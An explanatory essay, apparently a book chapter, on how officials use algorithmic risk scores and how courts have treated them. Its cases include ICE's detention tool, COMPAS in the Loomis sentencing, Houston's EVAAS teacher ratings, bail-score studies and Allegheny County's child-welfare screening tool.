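This reasoning depended on having thousands of records. Federal law bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary decision to detain a particular person, so someone who knew only about their own case could not have made the argument. They could ask an immigration judge for bond, and according to the complaint about 40% of detainees who got a full hearing succeeded. But that could take weeks or months. Abraham Uzategui, one of the two named plaintiffs, was arrested on 18 February 2020 and given until 9 April to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. (The other, Jose Velesaca, had already lost his bond hearing because of his drink-driving record. An individual assessment doesn't guarantee release.)

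In March 2020, Hellerstein barred the New York office from treating people more strictly than it had before 6 June 2017. The order was preliminary, based on what the plaintiffs were likely to prove, and did not require ICE to change the software. It also set a low standard, because the office had detained 94% of eligible people without bond in 2016.

### The settlement and the new detention policy

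ICE appealed but withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. The two sides settled in March 2022. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to assess each person individually, explain the decision on a worksheet, and give the plaintiffs' lawyers regular data for three years. More than a year into the Biden administration, the tool still could not recommend release or bond alone, and the settlement did not change that. ICE agreed to remind its New York officers that both options "are always available" and that the RCA "is not the final decisionmaker".

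The reminder made almost no difference. Between March 2022 and February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for another 0.4%, Newsday reported. Nearly all of that period fell under Biden, so Trump's enforcement policy cannot fully explain the low release rate. Hellerstein ruled in 2025 that ICE had broken the settlement. He ordered it to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day it failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. By then many officers had presumably spent years in an office where detention was the normal result, and restoring the old recommendations might not have changed that either.

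A new legal position has since made the tool irrelevant to many cases. In July 2025, ICE told its staff that people who had entered the country without official admission were subject to mandatory detention, even if they had lived there for years. They could leave detention only through a special form of parole and could not ask an immigration judge for bond, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Under this position, ICE would have no discretion over Velesaca, who had entered unlawfully, even if his risk score was low. Uzategui had entered on a visitor's visa and overstayed, so ICE could still consider releasing him.

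Federal appeals courts disagree about the mandatory detention policy. The court that covers New York rejected it on 28 April 2026 (Montoya-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). On 1 October, the Supreme Court agreed to decide the question (CBS News, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*). If the government loses, ICE will again have to make individual decisions about a very large number of people.

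It is unclear how much ICE still uses the RCA. The most recent assessments in a public release of its records date from September 2023, according to Migrant Insider's *The Detention State*. Release has become rarer nationally. The Deportation Data Project's *Report on First Nine Months of Immigration Enforcement Under Trump II* found that the chance of being released within two months of an arrest had fallen from 16% to 3%.

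### A limit in one direction in Spain

Spain openly restricts police discretion through VioGén, a system that the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007 to protect victims of domestic violence. When a woman reports abuse, an officer answers questions about the violence, the suspect and her circumstances. The software rates the danger of further violence, and the rating determines how much protection the police must give her. Officers may raise the rating but not lower it.

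The argument for this rule is that missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 women each have a 10% chance of a serious attack that police protection would prevent, and that one such attack is as bad as 20 cases of unnecessary protection. Leaving all the women unprotected leads to 10 attacks, which are as bad as 200 cases of unnecessary protection. Protecting all of them leads to only 90 such cases. An officer who lowered every rating because each woman would probably be safe would be right 90% of the time but do more harm than good.

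The calculation assumes that there are enough police to go round. If there aren't, a rating that nobody can lower may take protection away from a woman who needs it more. The rule also does nothing about a rating that is too low unless an officer notices and raises it, which seems to be uncommon. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases. Many of those ratings may have been right, so the figure does not measure automation bias, but it does mean that a woman's protection usually depends on the software's first answer. (Bail judges, who may depart from a score in either direction, do so much more often.)

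ICE could make a similar argument for leaning towards detention, since a released person might commit a serious crime. But its false alarms do much more harm than an unnecessary police patrol, because a misjudged person spends weeks or months in jail. The law also required ICE to consider releasing people who posed little risk, while Spain's rule lets officers give a woman more protection, which is what the rule is meant to encourage.

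## Secret scores in a Wisconsin sentencing and in Houston schools

Officials in a Wisconsin court and in Houston's schools used scores without knowing how they were calculated, because each vendor treated its method as a trade secret. ICE, by contrast, knew how its own risk score worked, though the people it detained did not. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis after reading that a program rated him a high risk, and Houston's school district used another program's ratings to remove teachers. Loomis and the teachers argued that due process entitled them to check the calculation. Loomis lost in 2016, but the teachers won on that point in 2017 and then settled.

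### What the judge saw

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the shooting into account.

The judge also had a background report on Loomis with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. As Bradley (2016) explains in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state supreme court's majority opinion, COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce a bar chart that scores three risks from one to ten: offending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored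 high on all three.

The defendant and the judge could see the chart and his answers to 21 questions, including that he had been arrested 12 times. They could not see how much each answer counted. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, point out that the COMPAS questionnaire also covers things a defendant can't control, such as how old he was when his parents separated and whether a parent ever went to jail.

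The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

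### Three objections

Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that nobody could verify a score whose formula was secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not seen. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could correct any of the 21 answers, and could point to other facts that made the score look wrong.

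He also argued that the score described a group, not him. Northpointe confirms in its own guide that the tool predicts group behaviour, and the corrections department explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never been violent. The department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases. The court accepted that a sentence based on the score alone might violate the right to an individual sentence, but held that the score could still help a judge who weighed it with everything else.

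Loomis's last objection was to COMPAS's use of gender, which he and the state understood differently because the method was secret. Loomis believed that being male raised his score, while the state believed that the program asked men and women the same questions and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The court did not need to settle this, because men reoffend more often than women on average and a tool that ignored the difference would misjudge both. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. Loomis had not argued that the tool denied him equal protection of the law, a separate constitutional claim that might have been harder to answer.

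### Considering a score without relying on it

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, and deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The score may not be "determinative" in that last decision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together, since a judge who finds that Loomis can't be supervised safely in the community has in effect decided to imprison him.

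Any report that includes a COMPAS score must now also warn the judge that:

- the vendor has kept secret how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
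- it was built for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

A judge can learn from the warnings to be careful, but not how careful to be. To correct for a faulty speedometer, a driver needs to know how far off it is, not just that some studies have questioned speedometers. When ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS scores with what people later did, it found that 40% were wrong and that the tool falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Even a judge who accepted those figures would struggle to use them, because correcting for them would mean treating the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, and defendants have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race.

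The comparison group is another source of uncertainty. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Loomis scored higher than 80% of a national sample but only 60% of offenders in Wisconsin. He would look like a high risk in the first group and closer to average in the second. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know which population the program had used. In January 2016 the Wisconsin Department of Corrections told staff about work on a comparison group for the state in a notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016). That would help with ranking, but an accurate ranking does not show that people with high scores reoffend more often.

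The justices also knew little about how COMPAS works. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides about it and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, and the court refused it without explanation, although Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

It is also unclear how to tell whether a score was determinative. Suppose a judge rules out probation when the reasons against it add up to 10 points, though real judges don't keep such a tally. In one case the crime counts for 5 points, the record for 4 and the score for 2. The total is 11, but it would be 9 without the score, so the score decided the case despite being the smallest item. In another case the crime counts for 7 and the record for 6, so the score changes nothing. If "determinative" means that the result would have been different without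 the score, judges may consider it only when it makes no difference. If it means that the score may not be the only reason, almost any sentence passes, because the judge can always cite the crime as well. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, which restates the distinction without giving a test for it.

In Loomis's case the court largely accepted the judge's account. After Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, which had only reinforced his view. He may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. But a judge can't decide the case again without having seen the chart. It is unsurprising that the score reinforced his view, because it draws largely on criminal history,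 which he had already taken into account. Loomis's 12 arrests could therefore count against him twice. A single sentence also can't be examined for a pattern, as the thousands of records in the New York detention case could.

Rubel and colleagues argue that Loomis was wronged even if the score added nothing to his sentence. Imprisonment is among the most important things that can happen to a person, and in their view respecting Loomis means letting him understand how the court assessed him. The law does not recognise this moral claim, but it explains why "the sentence would have been the same" is an incomplete answer to someone who asks why a machine rated him as dangerous.

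The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Wisconsin's prisons and probation offices still use COMPAS to assess people from intake onwards, according to a state Department of Corrections report for the 2025 fiscal year.

### From pupils' tests to a teacher's rating

Houston began rating teachers by their pupils' test results in the 2011–12 school year. It licensed a model called EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System) from the software company SAS. "Value-added" models try to measure how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined this one in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017):

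1. The software compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the statewide average for that grade or course.
2. It divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the figure might be off by chance. The result was the Teacher Gain Index.
3. The index placed the teacher in one of five ratings.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or higher | Well above |
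| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Lower than −2 | Well below |

Suppose that two teachers' pupils both progress 3 points less than the state average. One teacher has many pupils and a standard error of 1.4, which gives an index of −2.14 and a rating of "well below". The other has fewer pupils and a standard error of 2, which gives an index of −1.5 and a rating of only "below". The rating therefore depends on how precise the estimate is as well as on how far the pupils fell behind. Scores of −1.99 and −2.01 also get different ratings, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

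The data assumption was that the model could separate a teacher's contribution from everything else that affects a child's progress. Rubel and colleagues quote the American Statistical Association's finding that teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores. But a small effect can still be real, and the teachers' own expert agreed there was "pretty good evidence" linking EVAAS scores to effectiveness, if effectiveness means raising test results.

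Principals still observed lessons, and pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal at first and 30% by 2014–15. But the district's personnel policy gave the software much more influence than those percentages suggest. In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It defined "ineffective" teachers by those scores and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of them. It then evaluated principals partly on whether the district met the goal. A principal who thought a low-scoring teacher was good therefore had a reason not to say so. The union also alleged that supervisors had to align their classroom ratings with EVAAS scores, which the district denied.

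In these dismissals, the software largely replaced the principal's judgement of who was effective, though it never dismissed anyone automatically. Over three school years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left, well below the 85% the district wanted. The union identified 12 members with permanent contracts whom the district had moved to dismiss over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took another post before any hearing.

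### A score nobody could recalculate

A Texas teacher facing dismissal had the right to bring a representative, hear the evidence and cross-examine every witness, but no witness from the district could explain her score. SAS refused to show its algorithms and software to the teachers or the district, and the district neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to check them. The district gave each teacher a list of her pupils and the share of their teaching credited to her, and conceded that she could not reproduce her score from this information. The teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code, could not reproduce the scores either.

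Each teacher's score also depended on other teachers' scores. If five teachers' pupils gain 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 points, the average is 10. If someone records the 8 as 18, the average rises to 12, and the teacher whose pupils gained 10 points looks 2 points below average even though her own data are correct. Across a state, a single error would move the average much less, but EVAAS calculated scores to two decimal places, and a hundredth of a point could change a rating.

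The district had told teachers that it would not promptly correct a known mistake. Correcting one score meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' reports. Judge Stephen Smith wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher would need the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers in a 1982 case who had lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their urine samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. An appeals court had held that neither a description of the laboratory's methods nor even a chance to cross-examine its director could replace a test of their own. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because chemists agree on how to detect cocaine but education researchers disagree about how to measure good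 teaching.

The district had asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. He refused on the procedural due process claim, that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were correct. His objection was that a teacher could lose her job to an arithmetical or clerical mistake and have no means of finding it. He granted the request on the other claims. Governments may use "blunt tools", he wrote, so it was not unconstitutional to judge teachers by a model of disputed accuracy.

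The district settled the case before trial, agreeing in October 2017 to pay US$237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The district had already ended its contract with SAS. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, the settlement bars the district from dismissing teachers over value-added scores unless the teachers can independently test or challenge them. Community Impact's *Harris County judge issues temporary order halting Houston ISD evaluation system* (2023) reported that a county judge temporarily halted a new evaluation system in August 2023. The lawsuit made a similar complaint, alleging that the district had not made its criteria clear.

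### Why the teachers won and Loomis lost

Smith cited the Loomis ruling as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome, and this was the main difference between the two cases. The Wisconsin judge gave other reasons for the sentence, and the higher court accepted them as sufficient. Houston also called its score "one factor", but Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard a number the school board used to define ineffective teachers.

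The courts also disagreed about what a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court accepted that Loomis could check only the inputs, such as his answers about his own life, while the Houston court required that teachers be able to check the calculation. The Arkansas home-care cases suggest that the Houston court had the better rule. An Arkansas patient could have confirmed every answer on her assessment and still lost hours of care because the software ignored diabetes. Similarly, Loomis could have confirmed all 12 arrests without learning whether the program had added them up correctly.

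The difference comes partly from the law that applied in each case. A Texas teacher's employer must prove a reason for dismissing her and give her enough detail to show any error in it. A judge sentencing someone who has pleaded guilty has wide discretion, and the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply. It is still uncomfortable that the teachers got more protection for their jobs than Loomis got for his freedom.

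### Trade secrets and the alternatives

Vendors want secrecy because competitors could copy a model that took years to develop, and people who know the formula could adjust their answers to suit it. *The Missing Algorithm*, a law-review note that favours more disclosure to defendants, accepts that trade secrecy encourages innovation. Northpointe and SAS also had a better claim to trade secrecy than Idaho had for its own budget formula. The argument about gaming is weaker than it sounds for COMPAS, because a defendant who shades his answers in an interview still can't reduce his number of past arrests.

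Smith reasoned that the vendor could keep its secret, but the agency could not then use it to dismiss people. This leaves the vendor's property alone and puts the burden on the agency, which can choose another product or demand better terms before signing a contract.

A court can also let an expert examine the code under a protective order, which forbids the expert to reveal it. Corey Pickett, a defendant in New Jersey, asked for this when prosecutors wanted to use a DNA-matching program called TrueAllele against him, according to Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic. The trial judge refused. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2021, reasoning that a defendant without the source code may be unable to present a complete defence, LexBlog reports. Protective orders address the concern that competitors will see the code, but somebody has to pay the expert. The Houston expert's failure to reproduce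 the scores also suggests that partial access may not be enough.

In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman (2019) prefers that outsiders test the model itself. He expects companies to use procedural safeguards, such as impact assessments and checklists, to serve their own interests, and thinks no one should deploy a system that fails independent tests. ProPublica's work on COMPAS shows that people can test a tool's accuracy without seeing the code if they have the scores and know what happened later. But such a test measures how often the tool is wrong overall, so a teacher couldn't use it to find out whether someone mistyped her pupils' results.

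A secret model may not always predict better than a simple one. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. A judge could work through such a model by hand, and a defendant could see exactly what each fact contributed. The model would still describe groups and use gender, but any dispute about how it used gender could be settled quickly. A simple model would help Houston's teachers less, because any comparison with other teachers depends on those teachers' data too.

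In March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on how much access a defendant needs to test this kind of software. The case, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, also involved TrueAllele (Bove, 2026). The program had calculated that the DNA on a gun was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. Anderson wanted the source code but did not get it. The court held that the evidence was reliable enough for a trial because the defence could test the program in other ways. The defence had the algorithm, a log of code changes, and the use of a computer running the program with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. Five other programs had produced similar results.

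The ruling concerned evidence at trial, so it does not bind sentencing judges or school districts. It went against the person asking for the code, but he had much more to work with than Loomis or the teachers. Neither Northpointe nor SAS had let them run the software on test cases or see the algorithm. If courts in other fields adopted the same standard, vendors could keep their code but would have to let outsiders try out the product. (European law balances secrecy and explanation differently, as a case about a German credit score shows.)

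### Agency laundering

Secrecy can also suit the body that uses a score, because it makes a choice look like a technical result. Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering, which hides illegal cash by mixing it with legitimate income. Someone launders their agency when they:

1. have the authority to make a decision;
2. hand practical control over it to a tool, a person or a process;
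3. present the result as neutral, relevant or reliable;
4. thereby obscure their own part in the decision.

Their later chapter, *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021), adds that the person must fail to account properly for what happened. It gives the example of a department chair who wants to abolish a subject but fears the colleagues who teach it. He appoints a committee that he knows will abolish it, then says that the committee decided. A chair who sends the question to a committee because he believes in shared decisions, and not to avoid explaining himself, is not laundering anything, even if he can guess the result.

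On this account, Houston laundered its agency. The district had the power to dismiss teachers, relied on EVAAS to identify whom to dismiss, and praised the model's rigour and reliability. This obscured that it was holding teachers responsible for things outside their control. The charge is partly convincing. The school board adopted the 85% goal itself and put it in its own documents, so it was fairly open about wanting low-scoring teachers to leave. The district's handling of individual cases is harder to defend, because it could not explain a score and had never checked one.

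Rubel and colleagues think the Loomis ruling guards against laundering, because a judge must give independent reasons and remains responsible for the sentence. This makes it harder for a judge to justify a sentence by the score alone. It does less to stop a judge who has already settled on a severe sentence from citing a high score to make it look more objective, since the ruling permits this as long as the other reasons are on the record.

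In agency laundering, people with a great deal of control let the blame fall on a machine. This is close to the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control takes the blame for a machine. Both can happen in the same system. The Arkansas nurses who told patients that the computer had cut their hours were not laundering agency, because they had no authority over the hours. The state officials who set the number of hours for each tier had that authority.

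## What bail judges and child-protection screeners do with a score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores like Loomis's because it trusted them to weigh a score against everything else they knew. Many legal safeguards depend on the same trust. Researchers have tested it by studying US judges who set bail and US call screeners who decide which reports about children to investigate. Both groups often depart from the software's advice. The judges' departures mostly haven't made their decisions more accurate, but the screeners caught many scores that a software fault had distorted, apparently because they could see information that the faulty scores left out.

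### A randomised trial in Dane County

At a person's first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to the court before going free. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 US counties use, is meant to guide that choice. It adds up points for nine factors, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The factors include age but not race or gender. A fixed formula then combines the scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

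Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which one judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, and decided the rest without them. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, so they could also compare it with the decisions the judge made without seeing it. An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

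| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed (25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it), because the judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others.

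It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Randomisation solves part of it. In an invented example, researchers randomly split 2,000 people into two similar groups of 1,000, and the judge sees scores for only one group. In the group without scores, 600 people get signature bonds and behave well, compared with 620 in the group with scores. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so the judge must have set unnecessary cash bail for about 20 fewer of them when given scores. The researchers can work out this difference without knowing how many people in total would have behaved well.

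In the real trial, the judge made mistakes at about the same rate with and without the PSA for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

The PSA alone would probably have done worse than the judge. It never decided a case, so the researchers could only calculate upper and lower limits for its performance, but they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white people. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Following the stricter recommendations would not clearly have reduced the number of people who got a signature bond and then broke the rules.

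The comparison between the judge and the PSA depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, which is a moral question. For violent crime, the judge does better as long as a wrongly granted signature bond is no more than about three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail. Many people would consider a violent crime far worse than that. With those values, the trial doesn't show which does better, though the PSA did not clearly do better at any weighting the researchers tried.

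The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to make the bail decisions. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, and it made more mistakes. A newer model might do better, but it would still have only the same dozen facts about each person, without what the judge learned at the hearing.

These interim results come from one county and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, but they fit the wider research. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the literature on criminal justice risk assessment and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

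### A default that Kentucky's judges often rejected

In Dane County, the judge received a recommendation as one more piece of information. Kentucky went further with a 2011 law intended to reduce jail populations. It required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for anyone rated low or moderate risk, though judges could still override the default.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge overrode the default in nearly two-thirds of cases, granting release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had always followed the default, the share of these defendants who got out of jail before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

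The default still had some influence, and the way Kentucky introduced it lets researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Judges could already see the risk ratings before June 2011, and they seem to have used them in about 80% of cases. The law added advice on what to do with them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, who now got a recommendation of leniency, with those just above it, who did not. The recommendation by itself increased decisions not to set money bail by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

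The recommendation affected decisions even when the rating could have given the judge almost no new information. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Albright's explanation is that if a released person commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that wrote it. Kentucky elects its judges, so this protection is valuable to them.

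Elections seem to affect judges elsewhere too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often doesn't seem to have made the public safer.

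(The immigration detention records discussed earlier also suggest that removing a recommendation changes decisions, but ICE altered its scoring at the same time. Kentucky did not, which makes its evidence cleaner.)

### How overrides widened a racial gap

The 2024 version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024), found that Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail at similar rates before the law. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants.

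Most of the gap between white and Black defendants seems to come from differences in how individual judges responded to the law. About three-quarters of it disappears once the analysis allows for those differences. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for any defendant. Little of the gap seems to come from judges following the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones.

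This can produce a racial gap even when neither judge treats defendants in the same court differently because of race. In an invented example, every defendant is recommended for release. One judge has 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and follows every recommendation. A second judge has 50 of each and follows half the recommendations for each group. Across both courts, the judges follow the recommendation for 115 of the 140 white defendants, or 82%, compared with 35 of the 60 Black defendants, or 58%.

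Black defendants had higher scores on average, so the scores alone would have produced some disparity. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. With judges free to override it, the difference was 9.3 points. A state that adopts a score to make its courts more consistent can therefore end up with a wider racial gap if only some judges use it.

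### The one judge in ten who improves on the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether some judges are better than others at overriding, which the evidence from Dane County and Kentucky does not show. It studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges were assigned to cases almost at random.

The study compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, a judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with a hypothetical rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A strict judge will nearly always see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by jailing more people, so holding the release rate constant tests how well the judge picks whom to release.

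On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the share of defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Those better judges were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to be how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk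 people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

This result need not contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge did better than the PSA, because the two studies made different comparisons, in different places and with different tools. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants but kept the judge's release rate. The Dane County comparison used the PSA's actual recommendations, including its much higher rate of cash bail. A score may rank people better than a judge does and still come with a recommendation that is too harsh. If the score replaced the judge, whoever sets the cut-off would decide how harsh the recommendations are.

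Judges may also use scores for reasons other than accuracy. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who does this hasn't deferred to the score, though the record may suggest that they have.

### How Allegheny County screens calls about children

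Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, gets about 15,000 calls a year from people concerned about a child. A call screener decides whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and an unnecessary investigation puts a family through questioning by officials who have the power to take the child away.

The county holds hundreds of pieces of data about the people involved in a typical call, more than a screener can easily read. In August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense them into one number. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the original version worked:

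1. The software collected county records on the children and adults connected with the call, including past child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health.
2. One model estimated each child's chance of being placed outside the home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child.
3. The software converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20. Each step covered a twentieth of cases, so a score of 20 meant the riskiest 5%.
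4. The screener saw only the highest score for any child on either model.
5. If any child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in".

The label is misleading, because a screener could still close such a call with a supervisor's approval. Staff therefore still made the decision, but disagreeing with a high score took more work than agreeing with it. Michigan's consultants had proposed a similar arrangement for unemployment fraud.

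The county's website says that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm". But the original models predicted whether officials would remove the child or someone would call again, on the assumption that either was a good sign of danger. Allegheny County (2025) says that many calls stem from a family's needs, such as housing, rather than abuse. A family that stays poor may keep prompting such calls. The models also drew on records of public services, so a family that had asked the government for help could have a longer file than an equally troubled family that paid for private help.

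### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that some of its database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the calculation could miss a parent's criminal record or an earlier child-welfare case. The scores shown to screeners were usually close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and checked what the screeners had done. The fault gave them a rare chance to study how officials handle false scores in real cases, because deliberately giving screeners false scores would have been unethical.

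The study covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, before and after the launch. It left out calls the law required the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse, because the screener had no choice about them.

Screeners paid attention to the tool. They still sent about 45% of calls for investigation, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for, but they chose different calls. They investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58% before the launch.

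But screeners didn't always follow the label. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried it and 57% of those labeled by mistake, even though closing these calls still required a supervisor's approval.

Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and only about 30% of the rest. When a child's displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as if the call had carried the "mandatory" label.

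The investigations suggest that they were right to do so. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those that had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Across all investigations, the share in which the county neither opened a case nor connected the call to an existing one fell from 63% before the tool was introduced to 56% afterward.

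Screeners were less successful at protecting families from scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as correctly scored ones. Even in the highest range, they investigated more than half of the calls mistakenly labeled "mandatory". This could be automation bias or ordinary caution from people who would rather visit a safe home than miss an unsafe one, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

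### What the screeners could see

Besides seeing the score, the screeners had heard the call and could open the county's data system, which still held the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. If the tool had missed three earlier investigations, a screener could find them there.

They also knew how to look, because they had done the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Their evidence covers the tool's first 17 months, and by 2026 the county had been using it for ten years, so many of today's screeners have presumably never worked without it.

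The tool's lack of explanation may even have helped. It showed only a score, so screeners who wanted the facts behind it had to check the original records. If it had displayed a summary containing the false zeros, screeners might have spotted the error, or they might have trusted the summary and not checked the records.

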